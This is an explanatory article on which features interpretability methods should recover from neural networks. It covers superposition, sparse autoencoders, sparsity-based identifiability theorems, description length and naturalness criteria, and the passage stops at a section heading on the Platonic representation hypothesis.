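# Which features should interpretability methods recover from neural networks? Sparsity, naturalness, disentanglement and their tests

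## How interpretability methods propose features, and why they need a criterion

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations governed by numbers called weights. Training on data sets these weights, not a programmer, so the code does not explain what any part of the network does, and researchers have to take the trained network apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into three steps: splitting the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses.

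Most interpretability researchers look for a network's features. A feature is a property or variable that the network represents, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a patch of an image contains a curve. Nobody has a list of a network's features in advance. Every method produces candidates, and many different sets of candidates fit the same network equally well. Choosing among these sets requires a criterion, and researchers have not agreed on one.

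### Activations, neurons and directions

A network processes an input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation. One can picture a list of 512 numbers as an arrow from the origin in a 512-dimensional space. At some layers the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, such as the ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for a position in the list at such a layer.

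A neuron is the obvious candidate for carrying a feature, and some neurons do carry one, such as the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. Most neurons in language models don't respond to just one kind of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a unit with a single meaning is called monosemantic.

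The usual alternative to the neuron is the direction, a fixed combination of many neurons. How far an activation extends along a direction measures how much of the feature is present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the activations that represent single words. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". This arithmetic works only some of the time. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, had a reported accuracy of 75% on such analogies but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

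In some parts of a network, interpretability methods can only study directions, because nothing in the design singles out individual coordinates. One example is the residual stream in transformers, the design behind current language models. The residual stream is a list of numbers that serves as a running total, to which each layer adds its output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the point with a thought experiment on word embeddings. If the embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow are multiplied by its inverse, the model behaves identically, but its individual coordinates mean something entirely different.

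### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis turns the use of directions into a general claim. A network, on this view, represents each feature as a direction and adds the active ones together:

activation ≈ b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset, each w is the direction of one feature, and each x is how strongly that feature is present. The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the step from features to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks should tend to use this format because most of their arithmetic is linear, and because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

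Lee and colleagues count five papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" up to the end of 2022 and 447 in 2025 alone, but the term still has no single agreed meaning. The strong version holds that all of a network's features are directions, and curved representations of things like the days of the week count against it. The weak version holds that some are, which is nearly impossible to refute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) goes further and calls the hypothesis a family of claims. For example, a direction that a researcher adds to an activation to change the output is a different mathematical object from a direction along which a researcher reads off a property. The two transform differently under a change of coordinates, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

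Lee and colleagues recount an experiment that shows how much results can depend on the choice of feature. Nanda and colleagues used probes (simple classifiers trained on labelled activations) to read the state of the board from a network trained on records of Othello games. Probes for "black" and "white" discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear representation. Probes for "my" and "your" discs reached 99% on the same activations.

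In superposition, a layer linearly represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular. For example, three features fit into two dimensions if their arrows, each of length one, stand 120 degrees apart. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, reading along the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, leaving the correct values for all three features. If all three features are active with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no readout can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

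The arrangement therefore helps when features are sparse, meaning seldom active, because collisions are then rare. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks trained to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Large layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

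Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since with more features than neurons some neurons must take part in several. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two perpendicular features rotated 45 degrees away from two neurons make both neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to train language models that were too sparse for superposition. Their example has one on–off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. The model's average prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues gave up on building monosemantic language models this way and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

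### Sparse autoencoders

Older techniques such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, which is too few if there is superposition. The most widely used replacement is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few items in a large dictionary of candidate directions. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

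z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E is the encoder's weight matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and the columns of D are the dictionary. Each entry of z is called a latent rather than a feature because it may or may not correspond to a feature of the network. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

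Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful ways of finding sparse codes, partly because they worried that a method that solves a hard optimization problem for every input might extract features that the network cannot access with its much simpler operations.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small. In the original recipe the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' sizes multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes latents towards zero. Researchers mostly want to control L0, the average number of latents active per input, but the L1 penalty lets them do so only indirectly, by trying values of λ and counting the active latents afterwards.

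The L1 penalty grows with the size of the active latents as well as their number, so it shrinks latents that should be large and makes the reconstruction worse. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that scaling the encoder down and the dictionary up by the same factor also lowers the penalty, without changing the reconstruction or which latents are active. The common remedy is to fix the length of every dictionary direction at one.

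Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero, so L0 is the k the researcher picks and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call TopK the most popular choice currently.

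Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU, a variant that gives every latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it stay unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, so training reduces L0 directly, though λ still needs tuning to reach a particular L0. A tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't affect the loss on a given input, so ordinary training has no slope to follow. The researchers therefore estimate how the average loss over many inputs would change, using the values that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same L0, and often slightly better.

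Researchers compare these variants mainly by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given L0. The reconstructions are far from perfect. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent autoencoder into GPT-4, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Accuracy matters, but even a perfect reconstruction would not determine which features a method should recover.

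### Why reconstruction cannot choose the features

Take any dictionary D and code z, and any invertible matrix R. Replace the dictionary by DR⁻¹ and the code by Rz. The reconstruction is then

(DR⁻¹)(Rz) = Dz

which is what it was before. There are infinitely many such matrices, so every dictionary that fits the activations belongs to an infinite family that fits them equally well.

Suppose a two-dimensional activation is (1, 1) and the dictionary holds the unit directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The code is then (1, 1), which means two features, each of size 1. Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees gives the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the code becomes (1.41, 0), which means one feature of size 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly. If (1, 0) stands for "cat" and (0, 1) for "car", the first code represents the picture as a cat and a car, while the second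 represents it as a single thing, cat-and-car.

The network's output need not determine the features either. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models (2026)* describes the same freedom at the last layer of a language model, where an invertible matrix can transform the representations of the context and of candidate next words together without changing any word's probability. Larger dictionaries add more freedom. With the three arrows at 120 degrees, the codes (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) describe an activation of zero equally well, even though the dictionary is fixed. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency (2025)* notes that a dictionary can be recovered only under strong assumptions about its structure, even when the data has no noise.

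Preferring sparse codes greatly reduces this freedom. Yao and colleagues observe that a penalty on the separate entries of the code permits only reordering the latents and flipping their signs. Which dictionary is sparser depends on the data. The activation (1, 1) needs one active latent in the diagonal dictionary and two in the unit dictionary, while (1, 0) needs two in the diagonal dictionary and one in the unit dictionary. If every input contains a cat, a car or both, at size 1, then "cat" and "car" give the lower L0 when fewer than half of the inputs contain both, and "cat-and-car" does when more than half do. If the two always appear together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* points out for the general case.

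A bigger dictionary could also hold all three directions, "cat", "car" and "cat-and-car", and describe each of these inputs with a single latent. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input can reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. A useless dictionary can therefore get the best combined score on reconstruction and sparsity, so identifying a good one requires another criterion. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measurable quantity to serve as that criterion and reported finding nothing satisfactory.

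### Three definitions of a feature

A definition of "feature" would supply the missing criterion. Elhage and colleagues weighed three and found a fault in each.

The broadest definition, which counts any function of the input as a feature, includes far too much. Cat-plus-car and cat-minus-car are functions of the input just as "cat" is, yet they look like mixtures of features. The properties that researchers find in networks seem more basic than these mixtures, since the same properties recur across models.

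Another definition restricts features to properties that people can understand. It fits the known examples well, because people found those examples by recognizing them. But it excludes any property that a network represents and people can't understand. If AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had yet described, that structure would not count as a feature.

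Elhage and colleagues had a less direct definition in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors meet this definition, since they appear across a range of vision models above a certain size, while a combination of cat and car presumably does not. They concede that the definition is slightly circular, and note that even a very large network may keep many of its features in superposition. If researchers have only ever seen a property mixed into polysemantic neurons, applying the definition therefore depends on what a larger network that nobody has built would do. This is the common case in language models, and the one for which a criterion is most needed. Elhage and colleagues did not insist on their definition and thought it unwise to settle on one early. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still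 found no satisfying formal definition in the field.

Without a definition of a feature, researchers have argued for five different standards. Those who favour sparsity prefer the dictionary that accounts for activations with the fewest active latents. Those who favour natural features want divisions that exist in the data regardless of the method, so that different learners would find them independently. Those who favour disentanglement want each feature to track only one underlying factor of variation. A fourth group accepts a feature only if the network computes with it, so that changing its value changes what the network does next. Researchers in the fifth group do not seek a single right answer and instead pick the features that best serve a particular job, such as monitoring or editing a model.

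## The case for sparse features

The world contains many things, but only a few are present at any one time, as when a photograph shows just a cat and a lamp. Researchers who favour sparsity infer that the right features are those that describe each activation with only a few features active. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, traces this approach to the intuition that the world consists of parts, such as a chair, the sun or twilight, that each contribute to a small portion of experience.

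Another argument for sparse features is based on superposition, and concerns networks rather than the world. Superposition works only when few features are active together, so looking for sparse codes is a way to undo it. Bricken and colleagues add that the features already known from language models seemed highly sparse, though there were few examples.

### From visual neuroscience to language models

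In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained an algorithm only on natural images, requiring it to reconstruct each image from a few active parts. The parts it learned were small edges, each at one position and one angle. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues recount in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) that these edges match what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to, and that the result supported Horace Barlow's hypothesis that brains efficiently encode what they perceive. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that many different algorithms, trained on different collections of images, learn similar edges, which is some reason to think the edges reflect structure in the images rather than the choice of algorithm.

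Several groups later applied sparse coding to word embeddings. In 2022, Elhage et al. suggested dictionary learning as a remedy for superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge then tried sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer, and in 2023 Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. followed with fuller studies of language models.

### Why a sparse code can be unique

When a dictionary has more directions than the layer has dimensions, many codes fit the same activation, even if the dictionary is fixed. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, explains how sparsity can make the code unique.

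Suppose two codes, z and z′, each have at most k active latents and give the same activation. Then

D(z − z′) = 0

If two codes z and z′ produce the same activation and each has at most k active latents, their difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the codes differ, some set of 2k or fewer dictionary directions must be linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a combination of the others. So if the dictionary contains no such set, the two codes are the same. The size of the smallest dependent set is called the spark. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) states that if a code has fewer than spark/2 active latents, no other code that sparse produces the same activation.

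The three arrows at 120 degrees have a spark of three, since any two are independent and all three add up to zero. A code with one active latent is therefore unique. A code with two active latents may not be, because if negative values are allowed, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) describe the same activation. Garfinkle and Hillar show that almost every dictionary meets the condition for k active latents when the layer has at least 2k dimensions, so 512 dimensions would permit 256 active latents.

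Knowing that only one sparse code exists does not help anyone find it. The exact search is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Minimizing the L1 penalty is much cheaper, and it provably finds the sparsest code when

k < (1 + 1/M)/2

where M is the largest overlap (the cosine of the angle) between any two directions. With M = 0.1 this allows five active latents, and with M = 0.9 only one. The second case is the worrying one for language models, because Bricken and colleagues found that latents with related meanings form tight clusters with small angles between them. Typical dictionaries with random directions do much better than this worst-case bound. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the standard result that recovery works when the number of dimensions n satisfies

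n ≥ C k log(m/k)

for a dictionary of m directions and some constant C. Doubling the dictionary then adds only C k log 2 to the dimensions required.

Linearly dependent directions undermine the guarantee of a unique code, however large the layer is. A dictionary that contains "cat", "car" and "cat-and-car" has a spark of at most three, so the theorem covers only inputs with a single active latent. *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary* (2013) points out that two parallel directions reduce the spark to two, and the theorem then covers only codes with no active latents. This is a problem for interpretability researchers because they want the code itself, whereas an engineer who only wants to reconstruct the signal may not mind that several codes can do so.

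### From the code to the dictionary

Compressed sensing assumes a known dictionary, but a neural network's dictionary is unknown. Hillar and Sommer prove that, given sufficiently varied data, the same spark condition is enough to identify the dictionary too. If m directions generated the activations, with at most k active each time, then any dictionary of m directions that reproduces all the activations with at most k active latents must be the original one, apart from the order and scale of its entries. An earlier theorem required both dictionaries to meet the spark condition.

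The proof is easiest to follow for small k. If only one feature is ever active, all activations lie on m lines, and a rival dictionary must have one direction along each line. If two are active at a time, activations that contain "cat" and "car" lie in a plane. With enough of these activations, one pair of latents in the rival dictionary must reconstruct at least two independent ones, so that pair spans the same plane. This plane meets the plane for "cat" and "tree" along the "cat" line, so both dictionaries must share the "cat" direction.

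Garfinkle and Hillar extended the theorem to noisy data, where the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to the noise. They also proved a version for the dictionary with the lowest average number of active latents, the criterion that defenders of sparsity use. This version requires an upper limit on the size of the dictionary, because otherwise a dictionary with one direction per data point would minimize that average. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites their work.

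The theorems assume that activations are sums of feature directions plus limited noise, that the codes are sparse enough, and that features occur in enough different combinations. Nobody can confirm all of this for a language model, and checking the spark condition alone is NP-hard. Garfinkle and Hillar's bound also calls for m(k − 1)(m choose k) + m samples, where m is the number of directions and k the number active. That is 32 million samples for 100 directions with three active, and more than 10³⁴ for 4,096 directions with ten active, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. Fewer samples may be enough, and stronger assumptions reduce the bound greatly. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results under random codes in which roughly r log r samples suffice for r directions, if at most on the order of √r are active. But those results apply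 only to dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, so they don't cover superposition.

Sparse coding can work even when no one has verified its assumptions. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images to half their original dimension. The directions learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but when the researchers correlated the sparse codes with the original patches, they found the edges that sparse coding usually learns from natural images. The sparse codes could be recovered despite the compression, which is what researchers hope is true of superposition.

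Even when a theorem identifies the right dictionary, training may not find it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with two features and two latents in which one latent responds to both features and the other never fires. The reconstruction is poor, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone improves it, so training can stall there. The paper also gives examples of autoencoders that have almost no reconstruction error but recover none of the true features. Choosing the number of active latents (L0) is another difficulty, because an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features, according to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025).

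### Few active latents, few latents or few connections

These arguments all concern the number of latents active on one input. A decomposition can also be sparse because its dictionary is small, or because each latent connects to only a few neurons or a few latents in other layers. These kinds of sparsity can conflict with one another.

The word "the" in a physics text can be encoded in two ways. The first code activates one latent for "the" and another for physics, while the second activates a single latent for "the in physics". For 100 words and 50 subjects, the first code needs 150 latents with two active at a time, and the second needs 5,000 with one active. The second is therefore sparser when sparsity is measured by the number of active latents. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in one of their larger dictionaries, and they thought the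 L1 penalty might be pushing too far towards such codes. They also thought the network itself partly works this way, because a dedicated latent can give a sharper prediction of the next word than the sum of a "the" prediction and a physics prediction.

Even when few latents are active at once, each can connect to many neurons. Neel Nanda repeated Bricken and colleagues' experiment on a different one-layer model and reported, in a comment published with their paper, that 92% of the latents' directions were spread over many neurons, while only 4% corresponded to a single neuron. Bricken and colleagues suggested that future methods could encourage sparse interactions between latents in different layers.

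### Description length

Description length puts the number of active latents and the size of the dictionary on one scale. Imagine sending an activation to a colleague who already has the dictionary. The message has to identify the k active latents out of m and give their values. There are (m choose k) possible sets, so with B bits for each value the cost is

bits = log₂(m choose k) + kB

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description among those that reconstruct equally well. This is a form of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are better. With seven bits per value, three possible codes compare as follows.

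| Dictionary size | Active latents | Bits to identify them | Bits for values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10 | 98 | 70 | 168 |
| 131,072 | 8 | 121 | 56 | 177 |
| 131,072 | 7 | 107 | 49 | 156 |

If the larger dictionary reduces the active latents from ten to eight, the code becomes sparser but the message gets longer. To avoid a longer message, the larger dictionary must reduce the number to seven or fewer.

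Ayonrinde and colleagues applied a simpler upper bound, k(B + log₂ m), to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. An autoencoder with 25,000 latents and 65 active needs 1,405 bits per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), while sending the 768 original numbers takes 5,376. They also considered a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, which they said needs 13,993 bits. That figure looks like a mistake, because their formula gives about 2,006 bits, of which 1,999 identify the entry and seven give its value. The autoencoder's code is the shortest of the three with either figure, even though the one-entry code is sparser.

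The same reasoning applies to "cat", "car" and "cat-and-car". A dictionary with a separate latent for the combination always has the lower L0. Suppose cats appear in a tenth of pictures and cars in a tenth, independently of each other. Adding the third latent lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, but it raises the average number of bits needed to specify which latents are on from 0.94 to 0.95. If 80% of the pictures with a cat also contain a car, the third latent reduces that number to 0.69. A combined latent therefore shortens the description only when the combination is common enough.

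Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest ones learned latents that resembled whole digits, and the least sparse learned small fragments or blurry patterns. The shortest description came from an autoencoder in between, whose latents were pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is appealing, but people can easily see that strokes are the sensible parts of a digit, and they usually have no such check for a language model.

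Bricken and colleagues had already tried choosing dictionaries by total information, but found that this measure did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Autoencoders with hundreds of active latents could score well simply because they reconstructed more accurately. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this problem by holding reconstruction error fixed. Because a short description can still be hard to understand, they also require that a person can understand each latent on its own and combine the explanations by adding them up.

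Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a related calculation to estimate how many features a layer holds. They treat each latent's share of the total activation as a probability and raise e to the entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares count as four features, and the count falls towards one as a single latent dominates. In toy models, this measure of superposition correlated at 0.94 with the known amount. In a real network, the estimate depends on whether the autoencoder has found the right latents.

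### Early evidence from a one-layer language model

The best-known early evidence that sparse codes yield meaningful parts is an experiment by Bricken and colleagues. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, leaving out 460 latents that never or almost never fired. One of the researchers scored a random sample of 162 latents and neurons, covering 412 ranges of activation strength, without knowing which were which. Including weak activations matters because many neurons appear to have a single meaning when judged only by the inputs that activate them most. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, with anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

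They also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation of each unit and then use that explanation to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. Guessing would give 50%.

Some latents were highly specific. Arabic script accounted for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Removing this latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Such tests are a partly independent check because the autoencoder learned only from the layer's activations, not from their later effects. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%.

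The researchers made two comparisons to test whether the latents merely reflect the text or the method. When they shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new autoencoder, they got many latents for single tokens and others they could not interpret. When they trained a second transformer from a different random start, the typical latent had a close counterpart in the second transformer, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

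The experiment is good evidence that sparse latents are better units than neurons. It provides much less evidence on whether the sparsest dictionary is better than a somewhat less sparse one, because the main comparison was with neurons. A one-layer model is also unusually easy to check, since each latent has a nearly linear effect on the output.

### From the sparsest code to the network's own

Dorrell's analysis shows why good reconstruction and a low L0 do not establish that a dictionary's latents match the network's own features. He derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 penalty, whatever network the activations come from. Independent, sparse features meet these conditions easily, because each still takes its full range of values while another is off. But an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that turns on only while another is active. Since every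 bird is an animal, a network might represent a bird by adding "bird" to "animal". The optimal dictionary would still split these into "bird" and "other animal". A researcher who found those two latents could not tell from the dictionary alone whether the network makes the same split.

Similarly, a single latent for "the" in physics text may be the sparsest description of an activation that the network built from two features and that later layers use separately. Defenders of sparsity therefore have to show that the network uses the sparsest code, which requires evidence from its later computations as well as from the activations.

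## The case for natural features

Sparsity can favour a latent for "cat-and-car". Most people would call this an unnatural way to divide the world, because they see cats and cars as the real things and their appearing together as an accident.

Researchers use the word "natural" for three standards. A feature may be natural because the things it applies to really resemble one another, because other networks also learn it, or because it matches a concept that people have. A feature can meet one standard and fail another. For example, many networks may rely on the same image pattern even though people cannot see it.

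### Real resemblance

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. All the green grass anyone has seen so far is also grue, so the evidence fits "grass is green" and "grass is grue" equally well. But the two statements predict different colours for grass first seen after that date.

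Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He defined "bleen" with the two colours swapped. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green" (grue if observed before the date, and bleen if not), so "green" would look contrived to them.

Dictionaries of directions have the same symmetry. The directions "cat-and-car" and "car-minus-cat" are mixtures of "cat" and "car", but "cat" is equally a mixture of the first two directions (0.71 times the first minus 0.71 times the second), so algebra alone can't show which pair is basic.

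David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are objectively more natural than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives the example that being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. On Lewis's view, this ranking would be the same if people had other interests or if intelligent life had never existed. The perfectly natural properties rank highest, and Lewis expected physics to identify them. Other properties rank higher if they have shorter and simpler definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Lewis called low-ranking properties "gerrymandered".

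A network can have gerrymandered features too. Suppose a latent is active on French text and on German text about chemistry. A researcher who has looked at a thousand inputs that activate it, none of them German chemistry, will label it "French". The label fits all the evidence, as "green" and "grue" both fit the grass, but it fails on the first German chemistry paper. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts is a real example. Lewis's standard gives a reason to count cat faces and car fronts as two features rather than one, even though the same neuron responds to both.

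The standard is hard to apply. For example, nobody can define "French" in terms of mass and charge. The philosopher Theodore Sider points out that "green" and "grue" may both need infinitely long definitions, in which case Lewis's rule would rank them as equally natural. Sceptics hold that the whole ranking is a projection of human concerns onto the world. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne suggest the more tractable question of how many of the roles Lewis gave to naturalness a single ranking of properties could fill. These roles include accounting for similarity, laws of nature, the meanings of words and sound predictions from past cases.

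Interpretability researchers mostly need the last of these, since they label a feature from the inputs they have seen and rely on the label for inputs they haven't. Lewis's theory includes no way to measure naturalness in a network, but researchers can measure whether independent learners arrive at the same feature.

### Agreement between networks

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that similar features form in different networks, with similar connections between them. Their main evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was that edge and curve detectors recur across vision models. This sample may also have favoured the hypothesis, because researchers readily notice features they recognize, whereas the mixture a neuron responds to, such as cat faces and car fronts, tends to be specific to one model. Edges are also close to the best way to encode small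 patches of an image, so finding edge detectors in many networks is weak evidence that those networks share features for "dog" or "tree".

Bricken and colleagues found close counterparts for most latents in a second language model, but that model had the same design and training data. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, four models from different developers with roughly one billion parameters each. Because the models split text into different tokens, they first cut the text into stretches that ended at the same point in all four. They trained a separate autoencoder for each model, with 32,768 latents of which 128 were active at a time, and paired each latent with the latent in another model whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. Then they compared the 50 places in the text where each latent in a pair was most active.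 For the median pair, 15 of the 50 places coincided, while chance would give almost none.

The agreement is real but limited. Some of the mismatch comes from the method, since autoencoders trained on the same network also differ from run to run. The researchers therefore trained one autoencoder for all four models. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four shared one list of latents, and each model's code also had to reconstruct the other models' activations. The overlap rose to 37 of 50. The shared latents accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83% for separate autoencoders.

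Because training rewarded agreement, the figure of 37 is weaker evidence for convergence than the 15. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, dropping the requirement to reconstruct other models' activations cut the overlap from 20 places to 10. The experiment still shows that the four models have enough information in common to share one dictionary with little loss. But they seem to use that information somewhat differently, since scores for each latent's effect on the output correlated at only 0.48 between models.

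The four models may also agree because they learned from human data, rather than because of the structure of the world. They all trained on text that people wrote, and much of it was probably the same text. Other kinds of data have a similar bias, since cameras and thermometers, like sentences, record the world at a scale and in categories that suit people. Pooling more datasets therefore only adds more human measurements. For example, any model trained on enough web pages will probably have a feature for HTTP requests, which people invented.

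This objection is serious for Lewis's standard, because agreement between networks would no longer show that a division is objective. It matters less to a researcher who only wants to know whether a feature comes from the network or from the method used to find it, because shared training data can give two networks the same feature.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason, beyond shared data, to expect different learners to agree. Most details of a system don't affect anything far away, and a small summary contains all the information that matters at a distance. An astronomer predicting a planet's path can treat the star as a point with a certain mass, and the same summary works for every other distant object. A wide range of learners, human or artificial, should therefore find that summary useful. Under the hypothesis, such summaries are also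 largely the concepts people already have.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a precise version. "Latent" has its statistical meaning here: a quantity that a model infers instead of observing, not a unit of a sparse autoencoder. Divide what a learner observes into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

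Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The equation for probabilities, called mediation, means that the parts are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them. The other equation, called redundancy, means that either part is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a friend writes two postcards in the same language, French or German with equal chance. Each card carries one word, picked at random: "chat" or "chien" in French, "Katze" or "Hund" in German. If the language is French, the chance of "chat" on the first card and "chien" on the second is 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, so mediation holds. Redundancy also holds, because either card shows which language it is, so the language is a natural latent. The exact word on the first card is not a natural latent. It satisfies mediation, because once you know it, the first card tells you nothing more about the second. But it fails redundancy, because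 the second card doesn't show whether the first word was "chat" or "chien".

Two learners can make the same predictions about the cards but explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the first learner's variable is a natural latent, the second learner can always work it out from their own, provided theirs satisfies mediation. This is because everything the two cards share must pass through the second learner's variable, and the cards share the natural latent, since each card reveals it. Only natural latents come with this guarantee. The second learner might use the word on either card as the hidden variable, so anything that is certain to be recoverable must be recoverable from each card alone.

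Real cases are usually approximate. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone flipping a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with every degree of bias equally likely beforehand. The second batch nearly always shows whether the first had mostly heads. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for the toss of a fair coin. Their theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether the first batch had mostly heads.

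Natural latents do not always exist, and when they do, they don't necessarily come divided into features. Suppose the friend also writes about only one animal, so that both cards have the same word. The cards are no longer independent given the language alone, so the natural latent is the language and the animal together, a variable with four values. Any relabelling of those values meets the conditions equally well. The conditions determine which information belongs in the summary but not how to split it into features, so an interpretability researcher still has to choose the split.

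A different division of the observations can help. If one card is always in French and the other always in German, and both name the same animal, then the animal alone is the natural latent. But the theorem takes the division as given, so somebody has to choose it. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis raise a similar point about its standard example, the temperature of a gas. Distant portions of a gas have the same temperature and are otherwise unrelated, but the laws of physics don't determine how coarsely to describe the gas.

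### The Platonic representation hypothesis

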